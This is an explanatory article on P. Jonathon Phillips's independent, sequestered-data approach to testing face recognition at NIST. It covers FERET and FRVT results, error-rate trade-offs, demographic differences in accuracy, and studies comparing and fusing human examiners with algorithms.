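# P. Jonathon Phillips's measurement-first approach and its legacy for trustworthy AI evaluation

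## Who Phillips is and how face recognition is measured

P. Jonathon Phillips is an electronic engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) who tests face recognition systems that other people build. His approach, which can be described as "measurement-first", has two parts. An independent body tests each system on data its makers have not seen, and people attempt the same task so that their scores can be compared with the system's.

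According to NIST, Phillips began working on face recognition in 1993 and joined the institute in 1997. He did part of the early work at the US Army Research Laboratory (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998, *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms*). FERET, the Face Recognition Technology programme, began in September 1993 with funding from a Defense Department counterdrug programme, and held its first test in August 1994. From 2000 to 2004 Phillips was a programme manager at DARPA, the Defense Department's research-funding agency. According to a biographical note, *Dr. Jonathon Phillips*, he ran its Human Identification at a Distance programme and was test director of the 2002 Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), part of the series of government tests that followed FERET.

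In 2022 NIST gave Phillips a career award, crediting him with "pioneering evidence-based decision making" for face recognition and biometrics (recognising people by traits such as their faces, fingerprints and voices). NIST also lists him as first author of a document on AI in general, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2020 draft on the properties an explainable AI system should have. One of his co-authors on the draft, Mark Przybocki, had written with him on biometric testing twenty years earlier.

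### What NIST does

NIST, founded in 1901, is a measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department. It develops measurement methods, supports technical standards and runs tests to make American industry more competitive. It does not regulate. Chuck Romine, then head of the laboratory where Phillips works, described NIST to Congress as "a non-regulatory agency". NIST also describes its AI guidelines and the AI standards it supports as voluntary on its *Super intelligence* page, which takes its name from a September 2026 executive order changing the official term for AI.

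A good NIST result still has commercial value. Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight* (2026) reports that vendors routinely submit algorithms to support their accuracy claims, and that federal agencies rely on the results when they evaluate systems. The tests do not determine whether anyone should use the technology. Developers take part voluntarily, but a bill before Congress, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), would require law enforcement agencies that use face recognition to undergo annual accuracy and bias testing by NIST.

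### Near-perfect scores that nobody could compare

In 1993, Phillips faced a field whose published results were impressive but hard to compare. Before FERET, he and his colleagues wrote, many papers reported outstanding results, usually more than 95% correct, on databases that usually had fewer than 50 people. Few algorithms had results on a common set of images, and even fewer had been through a standard test that kept training and test images separate. Each research group chose its own pictures, assumptions and scoring method. The team wrote in 1998 that this was still true.

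Small databases make a face recognition system look more accurate than it is. A program that must pick one face out of 50 has only 49 wrong faces to confuse with the right one, and there may be no lookalike among them. Small test sets also make systems hard to compare, because on 50 photographs the difference between 94% and 98% correct is only two photographs. A developer who keeps adjusting a program until it does well on those same 50 learns little about how it will perform on new ones.

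FERET used a large shared database and one set of published rules for everybody. Part of the database was sequestered, meaning it was withheld from the developers until the test. Before any such test can be scored, somebody has to decide what counts as an error.

### Two tasks

Face recognition covers two tasks. In verification, a person claims an identity, perhaps by presenting a passport, and the system checks the claim by comparing the live face with one stored image. In identification, the system compares an unknown face, called a probe, with a gallery of known people.

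Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, divide identification into two cases. In the first, the person is certain to be in the gallery, and the system only has to work out whose face it is. The usual measure is how often the right answer comes first, or among the first few. Police searching a file of mug shots may be willing to look through the top twenty candidates, in which case the top-twenty rate matters most to them. In the second case, the person may be a stranger, so the system must first decide whether it knows the face at all. This case is harder and more realistic, since the system can now wrongly name someone who was never in the gallery.

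An identification rate is close to meaningless without the size of the gallery. Suppose a system wrongly matches one in every thousand pairs of different people. At a door, where it makes a single comparison, an impostor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting in. If the same system searches a gallery of 1,000 people for someone who isn't in it, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

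### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Both tasks use the same operation. The algorithm turns each face image into a list of numbers, compares two lists and returns a similarity score. The system then judges the faces to be the same person if the score is at or above a threshold, and different people otherwise.

Each algorithm scores on its own scale, so the score is not a percentage or the probability that the two faces match. *State of the Art in Biometrics* (2024), a set of NIST slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, gives scores for two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's 2021 algorithm scored the pair at 7438.78, and another's 2022 algorithm scored it at 0.38308. Both were strong matches, because each algorithm would give a score that high to fewer than one in two million pairs of different people. An older algorithm from a third company returned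 0.562, which is higher than 0.38308, but failed to match the pair. Different systems can be compared by their error rates, but not by their scores.

There are two of them, and each depends on the threshold, here written τ:

- False accept rate at τ = different-person comparisons scoring τ or more ÷ all different-person comparisons
- False reject rate at τ = same-person comparisons scoring below τ ÷ all same-person comparisons

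The literature also uses "false alarm rate" and "false match rate", which are closely related to the false accept rate. The verification rate that Phillips often reports is one minus the false reject rate.

An invented example shows the trade-off between them. Ten same-person pairs score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.40, and ten different-person pairs score 0.72, 0.63, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.35, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08. The system is decent, but the two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

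| Threshold | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 60% |

The algorithm is the same in every row, but the owner applies a stricter standard from the first row to the last. In the last row, the system keeps out every impostor but also turns away six of ten legitimate users. A vendor could truthfully advertise "no false accepts" from the bottom row or "90% of users recognised" from the top one. This is why Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, says in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that an algorithm's accuracy cannot be stated as a single percentage.

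The fair way to compare two systems is to fix one error rate and compare the other. The 2011 chapter cites false reject rates at a false accept rate of one in a thousand. The NIST slides of 2024 use one in a million, a sign of how far the technology has advanced. Measuring such small rates requires large tests. With ten different-person pairs, the smallest observable nonzero false accept rate is 10%, and a claim about a rate of one in a million requires many millions of comparisons.

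The choice of "different people" also matters. The simplest method reuses the same faces, comparing each person in the test with everyone else in the gallery. Phillips and colleagues noted the complaint that real impostors may be people the system has never enrolled. A stricter method draws the false claims from a separate set of people who are not in the gallery.

### The ROC curve and AUC

Four thresholds give four pairs of error rates. Plotting the results for every possible threshold, with the false accept rate on the horizontal axis and the share of same-person pairs correctly accepted on the vertical axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. In the example, the curve passes through 40% correctly accepted at a false accept rate of zero, 60% at 10%, 80% at 20% and 90% at 30%. A perfect system would reach 100% at a false accept rate of zero, while a system that guessed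 would follow the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

A system's curve shows its error rates at every threshold under one set of conditions, and it shifts when those conditions change. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (2000), by Phillips, Martin, Wilson and Przybocki, reports an example from NIST's tests of speaker recognition, the voice equivalent of face verification. When callers used a different telephone number but the same type of handset, cutting the false accept rate from 10% to 1% raised the false reject rate from 7% to 21%. With a different type of handset, the same cut raised it from 25% to 63%, and no threshold would have matched the accuracy achieved with the same type.

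Error rates depend on the people being tested as well as the equipment. In FRVT 2002, the testers chose thresholds using the whole test population, then applied them unchanged to twelve galleries, each of 3,000 different people. Both error rates varied from gallery to gallery, so a buyer who copies a threshold from a test report should not expect exactly the error rates reported for it.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes the whole curve in one number, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, counting ties as half. The example allows 100 such comparisons, and the same-person pair scores higher in 89 of them, so the AUC is 0.89.

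Because AUC needs no threshold, it suits comparisons between people and machines. One examiner may say "same person" readily and another only when certain, but if they rank the pairs equally well, they get the same AUC. Its weakness is that it averages over thresholds nobody would use. The part of the curve with false accept rates below one in a thousand, where a secure system might have to operate, can contribute at most 0.001 to the total, so two systems could have nearly the same AUC and perform very differently at those rates. For a similar reason, Phillips and his co-authors drew the false-alarm axis of their ROC curves on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the low error rates that matter in applications.

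### Three levels of test

Error rates describe what was tested, which may be a piece of software or a whole working installation. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* sorts tests into three levels on this basis, and NIST still uses this division.

A technology evaluation, such as FERET, tests algorithms on stored data. Every participant gets the same images, so the comparison is fair and anyone with the data can repeat it. It is the cheapest way to test at scale, but according to the slides by Grother and colleagues, it misses faces that the camera never captures properly and whatever a human operator does after the algorithm gives its answer.

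A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including its sensor, in a simulated use such as admitting staff to a secure room. Each system takes its own pictures, so no two work from identical data. Testers try to reduce the difference by collecting the samples close together in time. They cannot repeat the test exactly, and time and cost tend to limit the number of volunteers to hundreds.

This approach reveals failures that occur before any comparison. The 2000 article describes a small trial of a fingerprint login system in which 40 fingers from four people were each tried on all 40 accounts. The false accept rate never rose above 0.4%, but the share of scans that the system refused as too poor ranged from 0.5% to 37%, and the person with the worst scans also had the most false rejects. Face recognition has the same problem, with higher stakes. The Congressional Research Service cites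 a 2025 study at a Department of Homeland Security test site in which some systems built on older, nonproprietary methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects but only about 76% of darker-skinned ones. A test limited to comparing well-framed stored portraits could easily have missed this gap.

An operational evaluation tests a particular system at a particular site, such as system X on the people who enter building Y. Its results come closest to what a buyer wants to know. But nobody at a real site knows for certain who the impostors are. A successful impostor is recorded as a legitimate user, so the false accept rate may remain unknown.

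Most of the evidence from Phillips's career is at the first level. It makes sense to start there because an algorithm that fails on stored images is unlikely to work at an airport, but a strong result on stored images cannot establish that an installed system works. This gap in the evidence remains, and in 2024 the US Commission on Civil Rights recommended that Congress have NIST issue a protocol for operational testing and require regular tests of systems already in use.

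### How accurate is accurate enough?

Phillips and his co-authors argued that the accuracy a system needs depends on its use, and they set no pass mark. A bank that fears annoying its customers at the cash machine will set the threshold low and accept more impostors, while the owner of a secure area will set it high and turn away more legitimate users. A system meant to reduce insurance fraud can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful, because it catches frauds that would otherwise have gone through. One that replaces an airline's existing security has to be much better, perhaps better than the technology allows.

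The number of people using the system also matters. At an entrance with 1,000 legitimate arrivals a day, a false reject rate of 2% leaves a guard to deal with twenty people a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the guard, the queue and what happens to the people rejected, none of which appears on an ROC curve. The four authors advised buyers without test results to ask the vendor pointed questions and err on the side of caution.

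## Government-run tests on data the developers had not seen

A buyer can rely on a test result only if the vendor had no influence over it. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* explained in 2000 how to run such a test, and Phillips and colleagues listed four rules in their 2011 chapter:

1. People who are independent of the developers and vendors design and run the test.
2. The testers sequester the data, so no participant sees it beforehand.
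3. The testers publish the design, the evaluation protocol and the methods.
4. The results are spread widely enough to show meaningful differences between participants.

The first rule guards against a test designed to suit one participant. The second keeps developers from tuning their programs to the test pictures. The third lets readers interpret the results, since an accuracy figure means little unless they know the number and kind of pictures used and the scoring method.

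The second and third rules partly conflict. The 2000 article asked testers to publish enough detail for others to repeat the evaluation, but nobody can repeat it exactly without the pictures. The FERET testers withheld most of their database during the tests and released all of it in late 2000, together with the scoring code. After that, the pictures could not serve as unseen data. FRVT 2002 used photographs from visa applications. For privacy reasons the testers published only similar-looking examples, so outsiders could check the method but had to trust the testers about the data.

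### The three bears problem

The fourth rule is that a test should be neither too easy nor too hard. Phillips and his co-authors call this the "three bears problem", after the Goldilocks story. If a test is too easy, every system scores close to 100% and the remaining differences fall within the margin of error. Very high scores may also mean that developers have merely tuned their programs to the data. If a test is too hard, every system fails and nobody learns which problems the field has solved.

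A useful test includes pictures of varying difficulty, some taken on the same day and some months apart, some indoors and some outdoors. Evaluators can compare systems on the same pictures to find which technique works best. They can also compare results across kinds of picture to see which problems are ready for field trials, which need more research and which are still out of reach.

### One table of scores

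The protocol makes it possible to run many such comparisons with little effort. The testers give each system two sets of images, a target set of known faces and a query set of faces to recognise. Developers must finish training their systems before the test begins, so that no system can adapt to the people in a gallery. Every image carries a random identifier, and the system must treat each image as a different face. It then compares every query image with every target image and returns a similarity score for each pair.

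The result is a large table of scores, and only the testers know which pairs show the same person. They can choose some target images as a gallery and some query images as probes, and compute the error rates without running the system again. Phillips and colleagues give the example of eight pictures of each person, taken indoors and outdoors, with two expressions, on two days. The testers can measure the effect of lighting by matching indoor pictures against outdoor ones from the same day, and the effect of time by matching indoor pictures from the two days. They can also divide the probes by age or sex.

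These tests require a lot of computing. In the larger of the two tests in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003), each system had to produce about 15 billion scores in 264 hours, or more than 15,000 a second.

They also allowed one adjustment after the comparisons. A company could submit a "normalization" routine, which corrects a probe's scores based on its scores against the whole gallery. At a false accept rate of 0.001, normalization raised the verification rate of one company, Eyematic, by about nine percentage points. It did not improve identification.

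### FERET

A team at George Mason University took the FERET pictures in 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996. The database had 14,126 images in 1,564 sets, each with 5 to 11 pictures of one person. Of these sets, 365 showed people who had already been photographed, which allowed the testers to measure the effect of time between pictures. Researchers received 503 sets for developing their algorithms, and the testers withheld the other 1,061.

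Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996), in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*, describe the first two rounds, in which the gallery grew from 317 people to 831. The last round used 1,196. For that round, the 2000 article gives the false reject rate of the best algorithm in each of four conditions, at a false accept rate of 2%:

| Pictures compared | False reject rate |
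|---|---|
| Same day, same lighting | 0.4% |
| Same day, different lighting | 9% |
| Different days | 11% |
| More than 1.5 years apart | 43% |

A vendor could have advertised the figure in the first row, but a police force searching old mug shots would have needed the one in the last row. The first row also illustrates the three bears problem, because 0.4% of the testers' 1,195 probes of this kind is about five errors, too few to separate the leading algorithms with any confidence.

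The algorithms' ranking also changed with the images, so the easier test did not show which algorithm would do better on the harder one. On same-day images, the University of Maryland's algorithm identified 96% of faces and the University of Southern California's 94%. On images from different days, Southern California's identified 59% and Maryland's 47%.

### FRVT 2000 and 2002

FERET tested laboratory prototypes. By 2000, companies were selling finished systems, and five of them entered the first FRVT. The ten that entered FRVT 2002 brought their own computers to a naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia, and ran their systems under government supervision.

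Eight of the ten participants took the larger test, on 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications. The testers chose people with at least three pictures each, partly to guard against filing errors, since a clerk would have had to make the same mistake three times for one person to appear as two.

No earlier face recognition test had used more than 1,196 people, so this was the first good measurement of how accuracy changes as a database grows. The best system put the right person first 85% of the time among 800 people, 83% among 1,600 and 73% among 37,437. Accuracy fell by two to three percentage points each time the database doubled. A simple model that treats a search as a series of independent verifications predicts an exponential decline, which did not fit the data. Using that model to extrapolate from a small trial would have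 underestimated accuracy on large databases.

Other results showed where the technology was weak. The top systems lost about five percentage points of accuracy for every year between the two photographs. At a false accept rate of 1%, the best verification rate was 95% for indoor pictures taken on the same day, but only 54% when one of the pictures was taken outdoors. Turned heads were also difficult. The testers partly remedied this by fitting a three-dimensional model to each picture and using it to generate a front view. In a small test with 87 people, this raised Identix's identification rate for faces turned left or right from 26% to 84%. The companies had not known that such pictures would be in the test.

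Phillips and his co-authors did not name a best system and warned readers not to treat the results as a buyer's guide. The results could, however, help a buyer choose which systems to put through a scenario evaluation.

### How quickly error rates fell

NIST used the same visa photographs again in 2006 and 2010, so the results can be compared directly. At a false accept rate of 0.001, the best false reject rate was 0.2 in 2002, 0.03 in 2006 and 0.003 in 2010. Out of 1,000 genuine users, the best system would have turned away 200, then 30, then 3. The false reject rate fell 67-fold in eight years, halving about every 1.3 years.

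Reusing the pictures over several rounds may let developers learn which changes raise their scores on that particular set, even though they see only the scores and not the pictures. This may account for some of the 67-fold improvement over three tests, but probably not much of it.

NIST's *P. Jonathon Phillips (Fed)* page makes the broader claim that the error rate halved every two years from 1993 to 2023. Fifteen halvings would reduce the error rate by a factor of nearly 33,000. Results from the first part of that period fit the claim well. *Survey of Automatic Face Recognition* (Phillips, 2007) gives false reject rates of 79% in 1993 and 1% in 2006, both at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The rate therefore halved about every 2.1 years, though the results did not all come from the same set of pictures.

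The later part is harder to check because NIST gives no error rates with the claim and the tests changed. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a February 2023 test with 12 million mug shots. Compared with the 73% matched in 2002, this means the error rate halved about every 2.6 years. But the 2023 database was about 320 times larger, so the error rate on an equally hard task must have fallen faster. An average halving time of two years is plausible for the whole period, but these figures don't establish it.

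### Differences between groups of people

FRVT 2002 was also the first test in the series to compare accuracy by age and sex. All eight systems identified men more often than women, and the same was true in each of twelve galleries of different people. The gap was smaller among older people, but its overall size is uncertain. In a separate summary volume, Phillips and colleagues put it at six to nine percentage points for the top systems, but on the same page they give the best system's rates as 78% for men and 79% for women.

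The verification results were less clear-cut. With one threshold for everybody, all eight systems accepted a larger share of genuine claims from men than from women. Four of them also made fewer false accepts among men, so they were better on men by both measures. The other four made more, so whether they were better or worse on men depends on the use.

The testers could not say why men were easier to recognise. They suggested facial hair, or greater day-to-day variation in women's appearance. The companies' training pictures might also have contributed, and the test did not control for those. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2011 that FRVT 2002 was not designed to explain the difference, and that doing so would take separate experiments. The test also provided little evidence about race, because almost everyone in the pictures was Mexican. The next largest group was 629 people born in China.

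NIST returned to the subject with far more data. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American mug shots and photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

False accept rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, while false reject rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. A threshold that let through one impostor in 100,000 from one group could let through one in 1,000 from another. In the immigration photographs, false accept rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training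 data matters. In the American mug shots, false accept rates were highest for American Indians. Women had higher rates than men, as did children and the elderly compared with middle-aged adults.

Grother and colleagues also criticised most academic studies of these differences for fixing the false accept rate and then comparing false rejects. Most real systems apply one threshold to everyone, so this method hides differences in false accepts, the errors that varied most.

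A wrong match in a database search can lead to a false accusation. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reports NIST's finding that wrong matches in these searches were more common for African American women. NIST used a single FBI set of 1.6 million mug shots for this part of the study. Some algorithms did not have the problem, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

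The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* uses this last point to defend the industry. It stresses that six suppliers had search algorithms with no detectable difference in wrong matches, and argues that this would be impossible if bias were inherent in the technology. The association represents companies that sell such systems, but the argument is sound, though it does not help people subjected to the many algorithms that did show a difference. Buyers have to find out which kind they are being offered.

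NIST still publishes these measurements. Its *FRTE Demographics* page, with tables dated March 2025, compares each algorithm's best and worst false accept rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. The page also discusses causes. Bad photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, can raise false rejects. Differences in false accepts persist even in excellent photographs and may arise because the training data included too few people from a group. These explanations are reasonable, but error rates alone cannot confirm them.

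### When there are too few errors to study

Better algorithms make this kind of analysis harder. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a system that makes one error in 10,000. On 100,000 images it would make about ten errors. FRVT 2002 divided people into 12 age groups and two sexes, and ten errors spread over 24 groups would be too few to compare the groups. In 2002 the best system failed on roughly 20,000 of the 74,874 probes in the largest identification test, which was enough for the analysis. A system with one error in 10,000 would need about 200 million probes to produce as many.

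NIST has responded with larger tests. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. The tests have also become harder, with profile views, pictures from airport kiosks and pairs of photographs taken twelve or more years apart.

NIST's face recognition tests now run continuously, and developers can submit new versions as they finish them. Biometric Update's *Idemia asserts top results for biometric performance across modalities in NIST tests* reports that NIST split the FRVT in two in August 2023. Identity tests became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), and other tasks, such as estimating age, went to a separate programme.

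Developers had entered more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Even the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs had a false reject rate of 1.08% at a false accept rate of one in a million. The best system of 2002 had a false reject rate of about 20% at a false accept rate of one in a thousand, though on different pictures.

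In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in most scenarios of the latest one-to-many test. A rank does not show the size of the lead. If the best algorithms miss about one face in 800, as IDEMIA's did in 2023, the gap between first and fifth place may matter less to a buyer than the quality of the camera.

### Stored pictures and police work

Even two sets of official photographs can give very different results. At the same false accept rate, the best false reject rate in 2010 was 0.003 on the visa pictures and 0.038 on photographs that police forces had sent to the FBI.

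Photos from an investigation may be much worse than the ones used in these tests. In 1996, Phillips, Rauss and Der described an officer searching a mug book with a surveillance photo as one of the main uses they had in mind, but their test images came from arranged photography sessions. The four sets of images in the 2019 study all came from official photography. Only the border pictures fell short of the usual standards for image quality, and they changed the pattern of errors. False rejects were highest for Asian and American Indian people in mug shots, but generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean in border pictures.

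In 2019 NIST's researchers advised owners to measure their algorithm's accuracy on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory. The advice is sensible, but it lets owners decide whether to test, whereas the US Commission on Civil Rights later proposed mandatory tests.

Many police searches also differ from the tests in that investigators set no threshold, and the system returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. It returns 50 even if the person is not in the database, so a difference in the algorithm's false accept rates has no effect at this stage. The outcome depends on the person who reviews the list. Grother and colleagues cited evidence that people vary widely at this task and often do it badly, but they did not measure human reviewers in their study.

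## Experiments comparing people with machines

Phillips has also measured how accurately people identify faces, mostly in work with Alice O'Toole of the University of Texas at Dallas. People already check faces at borders and in police stations, and they make mistakes, so judging whether a machine helps requires comparing its error rate with theirs. A system that turns away one genuine traveller in ten would be better than officers who turn away one in five, but worse than officers who turn away one in twenty. The measured accuracy of people on the same task as the machine is called the human baseline.

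In *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (2007), O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues pointed out that almost nobody had compared face recognition algorithms with people. People did most of the face checking in security work, so without that comparison it was unclear whether algorithms were making security better or worse.

### Students against seven algorithms

The 2007 experiment used data from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a US government competition that began in 2004. The competition had looser rules than the FRVT, because developers ran their own programs and sent NIST the similarity scores. In the hardest part, each program compared passport-style portraits with pictures taken in places such as corridors. At a false accept rate of 0.001, the seven algorithms had a median verification rate of 42%. When the lighting was controlled in both pictures, the median for 17 algorithms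 was 91%.

The hard test had 16,028 portraits and 8,014 other pictures, which makes about 128 million pairs, far too many for people to judge. O'Toole and her colleagues chose a sample using an algorithm based on principal components analysis, a standard technique from the early 1990s. They called a same-person pair difficult if its similarity score was more than two standard deviations below the average for same-person pairs, and a different-person pair difficult if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average for different-person pairs. Easy pairs had scores equally far from those averages in the opposite direction. Both faces in a pair were Caucasian and of the same sex, so neither people nor programs could use race or sex to tell them apart.

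Forty-nine students judged 240 pairs, half of them easy and half difficult. They saw each pair for two seconds and rated it from "sure they are the same" to "sure they are not the same". Three of the seven algorithms beat the students on the difficult pairs, and six beat them on the easy ones. An algorithm that recognised fewer than half of genuine users at a strict threshold could still be better than a person.

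Another 22 students with unlimited time did no better than those given two seconds, while 20 given only half a second did clearly worse. The use of unfamiliar faces is a more important limitation than the two-second limit. People are much better at recognising faces they know, so the result applies to a guard checking strangers but provides little evidence about human face recognition in general. The sample was also too small to cover the strict thresholds that secure sites use.

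Phillips, O'Toole and Narvekar (2008) followed up with algorithms from FRVT 2006 in *Humans versus Algorithms*, and again found that machines could compete with people when the lighting changed. They also found that people and machines differed in ways that made it useful to combine their scores.

### An other-race effect in algorithms

People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011), Phillips, Jiang and colleagues tested whether algorithms also show this effect. They combined eight FRVT 2006 algorithms from France, Germany and the United States into one "Western" algorithm, and five from China, Japan and Korea into one "East Asian" algorithm.

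Each program had its own scale, so the team subtracted the program's median score from each of its scores, divided by the typical distance from that median, and added up the results:

combined score = Σ (score − median) ÷ median absolute deviation

They estimated the medians and deviations from only 6,849 of about seven million scores to avoid tuning the formula too closely to one dataset.

The first experiment used every available pair of young adults, about 3.4 million Caucasian and 205,000 East Asian pairs. At low false accept rates, the Western algorithm was better on Caucasian faces and the East Asian algorithm was better on East Asian faces.

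In the second experiment, 16 Caucasian and 10 East Asian students judged 80 face pairs matched for sex and age group. The students showed the usual other-race effect. Both algorithms were more accurate on the Caucasian faces, but the difference was much larger for the Western algorithm. The race of the faces also affected the algorithms' accuracy more than the students'.

The human baseline made it possible to check whether one set of faces was simply harder. The students as a whole showed no statistically significant difference between the two sets, although with 26 students a small difference could easily go undetected. At low false accept rates the algorithms did better overall on East Asian faces, but by AUC, which covers all thresholds, they did better on Caucasian faces.

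Training data is a plausible cause of the bias. The Grand Challenge images, which all the developers had probably used, were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian. Phillips and colleagues could not confirm this cause because NIST had received finished programs without their code or training images. They recommended testing an algorithm on people with the same demographic mix as those it will be used on. Leaving face recognition to people would not remove the bias, since people have it too. In a talk at a NIST conference, Cavazos (2020) listed the belief that human judgment would solve the problem among the myths about race and face recognition.

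### Examiners, superrecognizers and four algorithms

Courts rely on trained specialists, though students are a convenient baseline. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people on 20 difficult pairs of face images. The participants included forensic examiners, who make slow, rigorous comparisons that may become evidence in court, and forensic reviewers, who make faster ones to generate leads. They also included superrecognizers, who have exceptional natural ability but no forensic training, and fingerprint examiners, who served as a control group with forensic training unrelated to faces.

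Everyone except the students had three months and could use their own tools. They rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Four deep neural network algorithms, named after the years 2015 to 2017, scored the same pairs.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 | A2017b (0.96) |
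| Forensic reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | A2017a (0.85) |
| Superrecognizers | 13 | 0.83 | A2017a (0.85) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | A2016 (0.76) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | A2015 (0.68) |

Whether a machine outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with. The 2016 algorithm was more accurate than the typical student and much less accurate than the typical examiner, and 35% of examiners beat the best algorithm. Job title did not reliably predict a person's accuracy, since every specialist group included someone who scored below the median student. The differences between the three groups of face specialists were not statistically significant.

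Examiners rarely made confident errors. They gave the highest "same person" rating to pairs of different people in about four of 456 judgments (0.9%).

The test had only 20 pairs, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people, so AUC is based on 96 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair. The best algorithm ranked 92 of these correctly, about three more than the median examiner. This is good evidence that the algorithm was in the examiners' range, but poor evidence that it was better. The team kept the test short because examiners were willing to compare only 20 pairs in three months.

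The choice of pairs also affects the comparison. Twelve came from a pool on which earlier algorithms had done poorly and even good students had often been wrong. The other eight came from a pool on which the 2006 algorithms had failed completely, scoring every same-person pair below every different-person pair. The team also used examiners' results from an earlier test to sort the pairs by difficulty. Nobody had selected pairs that were hard for the 2017 algorithms, so the test may have made those algorithms look better relative to people.

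The study was also not an independent evaluation like the FRVT, because the researchers who ran the algorithms were co-authors, and three of them were named as inventors in a patent application covering parts of the two 2017 algorithms. However, the team checked that none of the four algorithms had been trained on images from the dataset.

### Averaging the ratings

Phillips and colleagues then tried fusion, which combines independent judgments, usually by averaging them. The median AUC reached 1.0, meaning no errors, when they averaged the ratings of four examiners or three superrecognizers. Averaging the ratings of ten students gave only 0.88, lower than the score of a typical examiner working alone.

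To fuse a person with a machine, one must first put the machine's scores on the person's scale. A simple way is to stretch them so that the lowest becomes −3 and the highest +3:

rescaled score = 6 × (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) − 3

The fused rating is the average of the machine's rescaled score and the person's rating. In an invented example, a machine whose scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a same-person pair 0.4 and a different-person pair 0.5, which is the wrong order. Rescaled, these scores become −0.75 and 0. An examiner rates the same pairs +2 and −1, so the averages are about +0.6 and −0.5, which is the right order. The machine's score can correct an examiner's hesitant rating in the same way. Averaging does not help when the score and the rating are both strongly wrong about the same pair.

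Fusing one examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's scores gave a median AUC of 1.0, significantly better than fusing the judgments of two examiners. Fusing an examiner's judgments with the 2015 algorithm's scores brought no improvement. The researchers suggested that people and machines have different weaknesses, which would explain why adding a good algorithm helps more than adding a second examiner. But a median of 1.0 on 20 pairs also means that the test was too easy to show how good the best combinations were, and they could still make errors in casework.

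Simple averaging also gives more weight to people who use extreme ratings. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, reanalyzed the same data and found that examiners most often chose +2 or −2, while superrecognizers most often chose +3 or −3. An overconfident mistake by a superrecognizer could therefore outweigh a cautious examiner's correct answer.

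### When fusion helps

In 2025 a team including Phillips worked out when averaging is worthwhile. Fusion helped most when the partners were about equally accurate, and the benefit shrank steadily as the gap between them grew. This held for pairs of people as well as for a person with a machine. The team turned it into a rule:

- If the person's AUC and the machine's differ by no more than a cut-off, average their ratings.
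- Otherwise, use the machine's score alone.

On one test, the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, the machine had an AUC of 0.947 and the cut-off was a gap of 0.092. A person with an AUC of 0.855 is exactly at the cut-off and so can still improve the machine's results. A less accurate person can help because they can be right on some pairs that the machine gets wrong, and averaging uses that information. A person at 0.80 would be too far behind, and the rule would use the machine's result alone.

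Pairing everyone with the machine was riskier than following the rule. The average AUC rose to 0.962, but 24.66% of the pairings did worse than the machine alone. The lowest AUC was 0.874, whereas no result under the rule fell below 0.947.

The second test was the 20-pair test from 2018, with the same 184 people and the best of the four algorithms. The cut-off was 0.188, about twice as large as in the first test. Pairing everyone with the machine gave an average of 0.944, slightly below the 0.958 the machine scored alone, while the selective rule gave 0.975.

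The team picked the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on a test and reported the accuracy on that same test. This probably overstates the gain, and it falls short of the standard Phillips has applied to vendors. The finding that a quarter of pairings did worse than the machine is unaffected, because it involves no cut-off.

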